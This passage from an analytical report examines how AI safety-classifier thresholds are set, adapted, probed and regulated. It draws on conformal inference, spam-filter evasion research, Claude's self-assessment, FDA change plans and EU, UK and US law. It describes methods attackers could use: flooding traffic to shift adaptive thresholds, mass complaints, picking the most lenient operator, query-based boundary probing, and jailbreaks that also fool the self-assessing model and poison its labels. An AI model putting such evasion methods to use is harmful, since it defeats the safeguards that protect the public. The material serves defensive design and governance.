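The rule treats a surge in attacks like a classifier that has become too strict, because both produce more flags. Even a classifier that ranked every harmful request above every harmless one would let 1,000 harmful requests through, ten times as many as if the threshold had not changed. The developer might not notice, since the number of flags would match the target and precision would have improved.

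On a day when nobody sends a harmful request, the rule causes the opposite error by lowering the threshold until the system flags 1,000 harmless requests.

Anthropic's similar target of refusing 0.1% of WildChat conversations doesn't have this problem, because the company measures that rate on a fixed dataset, which an attack on the live product doesn't change. A budget for live traffic makes more sense when people have to read the flagged conversations. If reviewers can read only 1,000 a day, it is reasonable to give them the 1,000 with the highest scores, as long as a separate threshold controls blocking.

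### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule that responds to errors instead of flags. Ordinary conformal calibration keeps false positives under a cap only if new harmless traffic resembles the calibration sample. Their method adjusts the cap as the traffic changes:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the long-run error rate the user wants, α_t is the working target at step t, and γ is the step size. The value of err_t is 1 if the system has just made an error and 0 otherwise.

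For wrongful refusals, each step is one harmless request, and α is set at 1% in this example. The system blocks a request if the conformal formula, (k + 1) / (n + 1), is at or below the working target, α_t. With γ at 0.005, the value in Gibbs and Candès' experiments, one wrongful refusal lowers the working target from 1% to 0.505%, which makes the filter more lenient. Each harmless request the system allows raises the target by 0.005 percentage points, so 99 of them cancel out one wrongful refusal.

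Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 199 / T, so the false positive rate is within about one percentage point of the 1% target after 20,000 harmless requests, and within 0.1 points after 200,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how the traffic changes. If the working target, α_t, falls below zero, the system blocks nothing, so it can't wrongly refuse a request and α_t has to rise. A similar upper limit keeps α_t from rising too far. Since α_t adds up the differences between the desired and actual errors, keeping it within these limits forces the average difference towards zero.

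The researchers tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would swing, with a target error rate of 10%. A version with a fixed target failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's error rate stayed close to 10%. They highlight four stocks because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all 12 they examined.

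*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. An average of 1% over seven weeks could mean no wrongful refusals for six weeks and a rate of 7% in the seventh. It could also mean that the filter refuses almost everything toxicologists ask. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed harms, so a classifier that scored requests at random could meet it.

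A developer could instead hold the rate of missed harms at 1%, counting each harmful request as one step. But if attackers found a disguise that made their requests look exactly like harmless ones, the rule would tighten the threshold until the system blocked about 99% of both. Whichever error rate the rule controls, it puts no limit on the other.

A large step size lets the threshold follow changes quickly but also makes it swing, while a very small one leaves it almost fixed. In the example, two wrongful refusals in a row would lower the working target to 0.01%. With 2,000 calibration examples, the conformal formula never gives a result below about 0.05%, so the system would block nothing until it had allowed about eight more harmless requests. A step 50 times smaller would avoid this, but the system would then need nearly a million harmless requests to guarantee a rate within one percentage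 point of the target.

### The missing labels

The formula needs err_t at every step, but the developer of a safety classifier doesn't have it for most requests. Someone forecasting a share price soon learns the error, because the actual price becomes known whatever the forecast was. When a classifier blocks a request, nobody learns whether the request was harmless unless someone investigates, and the text alone may not be enough to tell. Usually, nobody learns when an allowed request was harmful either.

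One shortcut is to count every decision as correct unless a user successfully contests it. The rule would then hold successful complaints at 1% of harmless requests. If one in 20 wrongly refused users complains successfully, about 20% of harmless requests would be wrongly refused.

Another approach is to learn only from requests that the developer knows are harmless. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate examples aren't a random sample, because they come from cases that the system cleared, analysts reviewed or customers confirmed. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that blocks the highest-scoring 1% of harmless requests, then recalibrates to the same 1% target every week using only the requests that the filter allowed. That sample excludes everything above the old threshold, so the threshold gets stricter each time. After a year, the filter would block about 41% of harmless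 requests.

Bista and colleagues try to reduce this bias by matching the calibration sample to the test data on features that affect the score. A developer could also have reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests. For swearing, it could let a few randomly chosen flagged requests through to see whether anyone objects. It couldn't reasonably do that for nerve agents, so it would have the least information for adjusting thresholds in the most serious categories.

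Feedback may also be scarce. *LiSA* (2026), which studies safeguards for AI agents, addresses cases in which failures are rare and the only feedback is an occasional user report. Repeated retraining is often impractical in these conditions, so the proposed system keeps the underlying classifier fixed and turns the reports into reusable guidance.

### Slow drift and deliberate training

A threshold can move a long way without a noticeable jump. If it rises by 0.002 a day, it goes from 0.3 to 0.6 in 150 days, and an alarm triggered by daily changes above 0.05 never goes off. To catch this drift, the developer would have to compare each day's threshold with a fixed reference as well as with the previous day's.

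Traffic can drift too. According to Bista and colleagues, if 5% of legitimate traffic changes in kind, a conformal cap of 1% on the false positive rate guarantees only that the rate stays below 6%. They add that monitoring can detect such a shift but can't restore the guarantee.

Monitoring may not warn developers that a classifier has drifted from their written policy. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), monitoring tools typically track incoming requests, the classifier's scores or an estimate of accuracy made without labels. None of these directly measures whether the classifier's decisions match the policy, and a new kind of harm described in ordinary language might not change any of them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* also reports that, in practice, developers define safety by what the deployed classifier flags. By that standard, a self-adapting classifier would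 look accurate no matter how far its threshold had moved.

Users could also move the threshold on purpose. Attackers can corrupt a spam filter's training data with misleading messages, but someone trying to loosen an AI filter might not need to mislead anyone. They could write harmless questions that sound dangerous, wait for the refusals and contest them. Each complaint would be justified but would still make the filter more lenient for everybody. Under a budget rule, they could instead send thousands of crudely harmful requests to push the threshold up, then send a better-disguised one that scores below it.

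Limiting how much one account can move the threshold would help, though an attacker may have thousands of accounts. A stronger protection is to let software tighten the threshold immediately but require a person to loosen it. The filter could then become stricter and stricter if staff were too busy to review it, and a prankster could deliberately trigger tightenings until it blocks legitimate users. The developer could reduce both problems by having each automatic tightening expire after a day or two unless someone renews it.

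### Claude reviews its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment system supplies some of the missing labels by having Claude assess each conversation after answering. Zhang and colleagues explain that Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The model has just processed the conversation, so the assessment adds little computation, less than 2% according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

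At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of those it rated high priority. The conversations that self-assessment misses are therefore mostly less urgent, at least by the stronger classifier's ratings. Model size makes a large difference. 凤凰网 reports that in another test, also at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. When the researchers left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples, detection of those harms hardly fell, which suggests that self-assessment can recognise some kinds of misuse it was not trained to find.

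The system groups its flags by organisation every night to find patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal. It once found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Self-assessment probably improves Anthropic's other classifiers partly by finding harms they missed. When it flags a conversation that another classifier allowed and someone confirms the harm, the company can use the conversation to retrain or test that classifier. This feedback is useful even if no threshold moves automatically. Self-assessment helps less with wrongful refusals, since a request that a classifier blocks before Claude can answer presumably never gets assessed.

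The system is much less useful for blocking attacks as they happen. In a test of live blocking, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic uses it after the conversation instead, when the attacker can't see the result.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation may be the one the attacker has just fooled. A separate classifier understands less of the context, but the attacker hasn't spent the conversation persuading it to cooperate. The objection is more serious if developers train other classifiers on the assessments without human checks. If a jailbreak fooled Claude both when it responded to the user and when it judged the conversation, the conversation could enter the training data labeled harmless and teach the next classifier to allow that jailbreak.

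### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in regulating medical devices that use AI. It reviews devices before they go on sale, but manufacturers may want to keep improving them afterwards. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include planned changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

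A plan has three parts, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The first describes the planned changes, the second sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, including what counts as a pass, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. The second part also covers how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the software and releases updates (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

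*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends limiting a plan to a limited number of specific changes, and a plan can't be a general permission to improve the product. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the plan should state whether changes are automatic or manual, whether they apply to every device or only some, and how often they will happen. Any change outside the plan needs a new application, although the guidance isn't legally binding. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised plans under all three of its main review routes for devices, and that changes must stay within a device's intended use.

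A similar plan for a classifier that screens hacking requests might contain the following, with invented numbers:

| Part of the plan | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Software may move the threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, by at most 0.02 a day. Only a person may make it more lenient. |
| Tests | On fixed test sets, recall stays above 95% and no profession has more than 1% of its harmless requests refused. Reviewers also read 500 randomly chosen blocked requests a week. |
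| Risks | The plan covers surges in attacks, false complaints and slow drift. If a test fails, the system returns to the last approved setting. |

These limits would have contained the damage from the budget rule. The software couldn't have made the filter more lenient by itself, and a person considering the change would have had a chance to notice the attack. The developer could also get approval for a retraining process like Sangfor's, with its data checks and tests, instead of for each new version, so it could still respond to a new jailbreak within a day.

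For a classifier, the equivalent of a device's intended use would probably be a particular model and a list of harms. If the developer released a model much better at hacking, a harmful request the classifier missed could do more damage, so the old threshold range might be too lenient. A new model or a new category of harm would therefore need a new plan.

The tests would be harder to design than those for most medical devices, because a fixed set of harmful requests goes out of date as attackers change their methods. If the developer can replace the examples whenever it likes, it can pass by choosing easy ones. One solution is to keep the original test, so that results stay comparable over time, and add a second test that someone outside the developer updates with recent attacks. The second test would have to be fairly large, because with 200 harmful requests, two extra misses lower the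 measured recall by one percentage point.

A safety filter would also need an emergency rule that few medical devices require. If a new jailbreak were spreading, the developer should be able to set a stricter threshold than the plan allows and justify it afterwards. The plan would need a deadline for that justification, or the emergency setting could become permanent without anyone testing how many harmless requests it refuses.

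## What can attackers learn by testing a threshold?

Each time a classifier blocks or allows a request, the sender learns something about where the boundary lies. Threshold probing means sending many test requests to find that boundary. Harmless users do a little of this whenever they reword a refused question, so a developer can't recognise an attacker from a single retry. Researchers first studied this problem in spam filters, where the attacker's aim was easier to define.

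### Classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can alter a message to lower its score, but each alteration has a cost, perhaps because the message then sells less. The spammer does best by finding the cheapest alterations that bring the score below the threshold, and making them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. A stricter threshold therefore catches more unaltered messages and makes some others too expensive to disguise.

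The researchers used the same mail as Androutsopoulos and colleagues, including 481 spam messages. Their simulated spammer could make up to 20 small changes to each message:

| | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the changes | 93 | 0 |

The recovery in the last row depends on the strong assumptions that the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works but doesn't expect the filter to account for evasion, and that the filter's designer knows which changes the spammer can make and what they cost. With another type of change, the anticipating filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary one missed 408.

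Dalvi and colleagues proved that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, if every alteration either reduces the attacker's payoff by the same fixed amount or is impossible. They left the general case open. Calculating the equilibrium requires perfect knowledge of how likely every possible message is, which nobody has.

When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. A change that fooled the filter in one round became a sign of spam in the next, so the spammer stopped using it. The filter then stopped treating it as suspicious, and it worked again. A safety classifier retrained mainly on recent attacks could stop detecting old ones in the same way, which is a good reason to keep the old attacks in its training data.

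### How many tests an evader needs

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and learns everything else by sending test messages. To succeed, the attacker only has to find a message that passes and is almost as useful as the original, which doesn't require mapping the whole boundary.

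Lowd and Meek's proofs cover linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and compare the total with a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the passing message that differs least from the one they want to send. If each feature is simply present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker can find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. In both cases the number of tests is polynomial in the size of the problem, so it doesn't grow exponentially as the filter gets more features. The second result is surprising because the attacker can succeed without understanding the filter. Lowd and Meek also proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever affect a decision is NP-complete, which means no efficient solution is known.

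To measure how many tests an attacker needs in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list. These medians exclude runs in which the attacker never got started, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek thought that an attacker who knew the field could manage with far fewer tests.

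The counts don't apply to a safety classifier built on a language model, which doesn't simply add up weights for words. They also assume that the attacker can send as many tests as they like, that the filter stays the same throughout, and that it always gives the same answer to the same message. A developer could undermine these assumptions by limiting accounts, retraining the classifier or making its decisions partly random. Lowd and Meek left open how well their attacker would do against a filter that was noisy or often retrained.

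### When honest people adapt too

In the spam game, only the spammer changes anything. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies decisions in which everyone has a reason to adapt. For example, if a school favoured applicants from homes with many books because such children do well, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule. People then see it and change their attributes if acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change.

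*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example of how people respond to a published threshold. Applicants to a school have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the value of acceptance, so gaining two points is worthwhile and gaining three isn't. If the school publishes a threshold of 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 will raise their scores and get in. If it publishes 52, it accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, because those with 50 or 51 will raise their scores to 52, while those with 49 would need three points. But the applicants with 50 or 51 then have to raise their scores only because unqualified applicants would exploit a lower threshold.

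Those two extra points work much like a safety margin. But the qualified applicants know the rule and can meet it, while a harmless user whose question falls inside an AI developer's margin may not know what would satisfy the classifier.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a public rule with nearly the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change depends on one value for where a person ends up minus another for where they started. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. The proofs assume that the decision-maker knows the costs and that people respond to them perfectly, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions.

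Even the best public rule can be a poor one if cheating is easy, and rewording a request to a chatbot takes almost no effort. Attackers lose out mainly when the new wording produces a less useful answer, as happened to the bounty hunters who softened their questions until they were nearly harmless. A classifier is therefore hard to game to the extent that the only requests that get past it are ones whose answers don't help much.

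### The three arrangements under probing

An attacker can take their time testing a fixed threshold, and what they learn works on every product built on the model until the developer revises the classifier. But the developer has a large advantage because it receives all the probing. If an attacker sends ten test requests to each of 1,000 operators, the traffic may look ordinary to each one, but the developer receives all 10,000 related requests, which are much easier to notice.

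With operator-tuned thresholds, an attacker can look for the most lenient operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three products run on the same model and someone wants help with a weapon that would hurt people who use none of them:

| Product | Share of traffic | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's assistant | 60% | 1% |
| Tutoring app | 30% | 5% |
| Story-writing app | 10% | 20% |

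If attackers used the products in the same proportions as everyone else, 4.1% of their requests would get through. Once they know which product is most lenient, they can all use it, and 20% get through. The bank could halve its miss rate by refusing more of its customers' requests, but 20% of the attackers' requests would still get through. If the story-writing app cut its miss rate to 5%, the attackers' success rate would also fall to 5%.

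If all three products use the same classifier, an attacker who has tried the story app gains nothing by trying the other two, because any request that passes the bank's strict threshold also passes the story app's lenient one. If they use different classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, a request has about a 25% chance of getting past at least one of them. Differences between operators' classifiers could then make the weakest-setting problem slightly worse.

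For harms that affect people outside the product, the developer can let operators tune their thresholds but cap how lenient they can go. The cap then determines how well the public is protected. But no developer can cap its rivals' settings, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two leading models withstood its tests, while those of two others were broken for under $300 each.

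A threshold that adapts itself to traffic is harder to map, since a test result may be out of date within days. But the attacker's own requests are part of that traffic, so the attacker may be able to shift the threshold as well as find it. An attacker who can't shift it could still keep sending the same few requests and wait for a day when the system is more lenient. Harmless users lose more when the threshold moves, because a researcher who has learned which questions the system accepts may later find them blocked for no visible reason.

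### What secrecy costs

A developer can hide the score, the reason for a refusal or the safeguard itself. Hiding the score gives the most protection for the least loss to users. A score shows an attacker whether a new wording came closer to passing, whereas a plain refusal looks the same for a near miss and a distant one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives some evidence of how much scores reveal. The company gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores and found that this let them refine their attacks and search in a more targeted way. Ordinary users would lose little if they never saw a score, since few would know how to use it.

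Hiding the reason for a refusal does more harm. A pharmacist who learns that the biology classifier stopped her question can rephrase it, apply for verified access or complain about that classifier. If she sees only a refusal, she may not know whether the cause was her question, an attached file or a fault. An attacker usually already knows which part of a request is forbidden, so they learn much less than she does from being told the category. They would learn more from seeing the exact words that triggered the classifier.

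Hiding the safeguard completely gives attackers the least information, but users can't contest a decision they don't know about. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 and abandoned it within about a day.

Secrecy also tends not to last. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project in which volunteers donated their data to help work out how a secret credit-scoring system operated.

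Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. The decision-maker designs the rule assuming that people will adapt to it correctly. If they guess slightly wrong, qualified people who would have adapted just enough to pass fall short. Because adapted cases bunch up near the boundary, a small mistake about where it lies can change the result for many people. They prove that the price of opacity is positive under a certain condition, though it can also be negative. In their experiments on loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer other applicants to learn from.

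A toxicologist in a large laboratory can probably ask colleagues which phrasings get past the classifier, while one who works alone can't, so the loan results seem to apply to AI in that respect. But the loan model gives every error equal weight. For questions about nerve agents, hiding the threshold from one harmful sender justifies confusing many harmless ones, so the case for openness is much weaker than for loans. For swearing or violent fiction, it is about as strong as for loans.

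A developer can publish its policy, its error rates and the category behind each refusal while keeping the classifier's scores and training examples private. Anthropic does part of this for cybersecurity by listing in detail what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. A programmer who is refused help with debugging can see from the list that the refusal was a mistake, while an attacker gains little from reading that ransomware is forbidden.

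### Random thresholds

Making some decisions random can also make probing harder. Braverman and Garg prove that a random rule can be more accurate than any fixed one when people adapt. If the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold, each extra point adds too little to be worth the effort, and people stop altering their scores. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that in most security games that earlier researchers had studied, the only equilibrium was mixed, meaning that the players choose at random between strategies.

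Suppose a chatbot draws a new threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 for every request, with each value equally likely. A request that scores 0.4 then has a 50% chance of passing, but someone who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Honest users who give up after one refusal would get through less often than attackers who keep trying. The developer could instead give each account a fixed random threshold, but then two pharmacists with the same question could get different treatment for months, and neither could find out why or correct it.

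Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require the same outcome for identical applicants. They also prove that a random rule of this kind is unstable. Once the rule has led people to stop gaming, the decision-maker can improve accuracy by quietly switching to another, so outsiders have to trust that it won't. Their results cover only decisions based on a single number, while a request to a chatbot has many properties. Randomness seems most defensible in deciding which conversations get a second look, since a harmless user selected for one loses almost nothing.

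### Making probing expensive

The safety margin is one defence, because someone probing the threshold first finds the margin's outer edge, where success gives them answers of little use. The other defences mostly make testing harder or shorten how long the results stay useful. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests that businesses that build on a model may also find it useful to run their own classifiers and monitor their users.

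If an account loses access after ten blocked requests, and half of an attacker's tests are blocked, each account allows about 20 tests. Lowd and Meek's attacker would need about 450 accounts to run 9,000 tests, or about 13,000 accounts to run 261,000. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if opening each one requires a payment card or an identity check, but hardly an obstacle if it requires only an email address.

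Under the same rule, a toxicologist whose harmless questions the classifier refuses 90% of the time would lose her account after about 11 requests. A developer should therefore ban people for what reviewers find in their requests, or at least for patterns that honest users rarely produce, rather than for the number of refusals alone.

Review across many requests can supply those patterns. Attackers also learn less from it than from an instant block, since someone who loses an account a day later can't tell which requests gave them away. But by then they may already have an answer, so review can't replace blocking for the most dangerous subjects.

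Bug bounties and reporting programmes encourage people who are good at probing to tell the developer what they find. Anthropic has found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. For Fable 5 it opened a reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other affected companies. But the channel offers no payment and covers only cybersecurity, and AI Frontiers says most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A researcher who can't report a weakness safely has more reason to publish it immediately or keep quiet.

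Fast repair limits how long attackers can use a discovery. A developer can quickly block the specific technique in a report, or change the design so that the whole family of techniques fails. Anthropic changed the design after government testers found a serious universal jailbreak. Quick repairs tend to widen what the classifier blocks, as the one after Amazon's report did, and a developer that made one for every report would end up with a much stricter system than it had planned. It therefore needs a way to decide which reports justify making the classifier stricter.

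### How serious is a jailbreak?

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, 2026, it proposed a scale for this purpose, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The scale has four criteria:

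| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | Anyone can find it online |

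SecurityBrief UK reported on a fuller draft in early July. In that draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but can't lower it.

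That discretion is useful because adding the scores can hide a dangerous case. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three criteria has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might let a single skilled attacker do something that was previously impossible, while the second might barely help anyone.

Discoverability also depends on what the finder does with a technique. The same technique can score 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but would get the full score once it was public. This rewards private reporting, but it also means a rating can quickly become outdated.

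By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have scored zero for capability gain, since several weaker models could do the same things. The company therefore had an obvious interest in a scale on which the incident would count as minor. The criterion is still sensible, but that interest is a good reason for somebody other than the developer to check the scores.

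The scale was not yet a settled standard by late 2026. On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the idea seems to have moved from one company and its partners to the industry's forum.

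Any scale based on capability gain has to be recalculated as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating also falls when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because the jailbreak then adds less to what attackers can get elsewhere. The lower rating would be accurate, but if every developer relaxed its safeguards in response, the least careful developer would in effect set the threshold for the rest.

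## Who answers for where a threshold sits?

Responsibility for a threshold covers four jobs: choosing the setting, approving or vetoing it, checking it from outside, and answering for its errors. One company often holds several of these jobs, and some are unfilled.

| Job | Fixed threshold | Operator-tuned threshold | Self-adapting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Developer | Operator, within the developer's limits | Software, pursuing an objective that a company chose |
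| Approving or vetoing | Usually nobody outside the developer | Developer, for the most lenient settings | Nobody for each change, unless a plan sets limits |
| Checking from outside | Invited testers, researchers and journalists | Almost nobody | Almost nobody, and results soon go out of date |
| Paying for errors | Refused users and victims of misses, plus the developer if it loses customers or a lawsuit | The same people, plus the operator | The same people, plus whichever company runs the software |

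Governments have occasionally exercised a veto. The US export controls of June 2026 made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, but they applied to the whole model, and no official had a routine chance to approve or reject its classifier thresholds.

British police forces divide responsibility more explicitly when they lend each other live facial recognition, which scans passing faces for people on a watchlist. According to the *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee’s letter*, South Wales Police has supplied vans, software and staff to two other forces. The borrowing force authorises the operation and is legally liable for any claims. South Wales can decline a request. If its representative has doubts during an operation, scanning stops and a senior officer of the borrowing force decides what to do. AI developers and operators usually settle such questions by contract,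 but the people who might be hurt when a classifier misses something harmful aren't parties to that contract.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one. A model's developer is a provider. An operator can be a deployer or a provider, because a business that builds a product on someone else's model may be the provider of that product.

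The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a business that only adds its name can agree by contract that someone else will carry out the provider's duties.

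Whether moving a threshold is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider didn't foresee when it first assessed the system and that affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. An operator that moves a threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, within a range the provider has already assessed, should remain a deployer. One that moves it far outside that range might become the provider. Providers of high-risk systems must also state accuracy figures in their instructions, which comes close to disclosing how the threshold performs. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

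Most chatbots aren't high-risk, and the Act has a separate test for the general-purpose models behind them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a business that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Moving a threshold uses practically no computing, so an operator could go from the strictest setting to no filter without becoming the model's provider.

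Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure compliance when a modification is too small to create a new model. The law firm is mainly concerned that nobody will update the model's documentation. A loosened filter seems to raise the same problem, since the developer didn't choose the setting and the operator isn't a provider of the model.

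Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the European Commission says include risks to safety and fundamental rights. A developer can cite its classifiers as one way of reducing these risks, but the EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum rate of missed harms. In principle, a regulator could treat very widespread wrongful refusal as a risk to people's right to information, though refusals that affect only a few hundred toxicologists probably wouldn't qualify.

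The Digital Services Act deals more directly with errors. Online services that moderate content with automated tools must publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these down by EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English and badly in Maltese. A platform that removes a post must give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user can complain, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint.

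Those rights would help the nursing student when a chatbot refuses to tell her about botulinum toxin, but she probably doesn't have them. Legislators designed the Act for services that carry or host other people's content, and the chatbot hasn't removed anything she published.

### The United Kingdom

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, comes closest to regulating a threshold itself. Its codes of practice recommend that some services compare uploaded images with known images of child abuse, using software that also recognises slightly altered copies. They also recommend that the service configure the software to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, considering how serious the risk is, what share of the software's flags are wrong, and how well the service catches those mistakes.

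Ofcom doesn't prescribe a number, so two services could choose different settings and both comply, but each would have to be able to explain its choice in terms of both false positives and false negatives. No other law discussed here requires as much, but Ofcom's requirement applies to particular detection tools, not to every classifier that screens a chatbot's answers.

### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. It also protects services that block material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. Courts haven't settled how either protection applies to chatbots. If a court treats a model's answer as the company's own content, the first protection won't cover harmful answers, so the company could be liable for them. The second might still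 protect it from most liability for wrongful refusals.

Product liability could bring a threshold before a jury. In California, someone who claims a product's design is defective can argue that a safer design was feasible, and the jury can weigh the danger against the drawbacks of the alternative. A stricter classifier threshold is always feasible and costs nothing to build, so after almost any missed harm, the victim could point to a setting that would have caught it. The developer's best defence would be evidence of how many harmless requests that setting would also have refused. A developer that never measured its wrongful refusals would have trouble defending its choice.

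The new state laws on frontier AI mostly regulate what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules. It covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage and loss of control by AI systems, and harmful manipulation. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so any error rate a developer promised there would become enforceable. Developers don't have to promise an error rate, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason not to.

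New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. At the federal level, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later.

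| Law or agreement | Does it reach the threshold itself? | What it requires of the process |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Indirectly, through stated accuracy | Assessment before sale, once the rules apply |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No | Assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| Digital Services Act | No | Error rates, reasons and complaints |
| Ofcom's codes | Partly, by requiring a balance for some tools | Considering both kinds of error |
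| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois law | No | Annual audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors, by voluntary agreement |
| US product liability | Possibly, after someone is hurt | Nothing in advance |

### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

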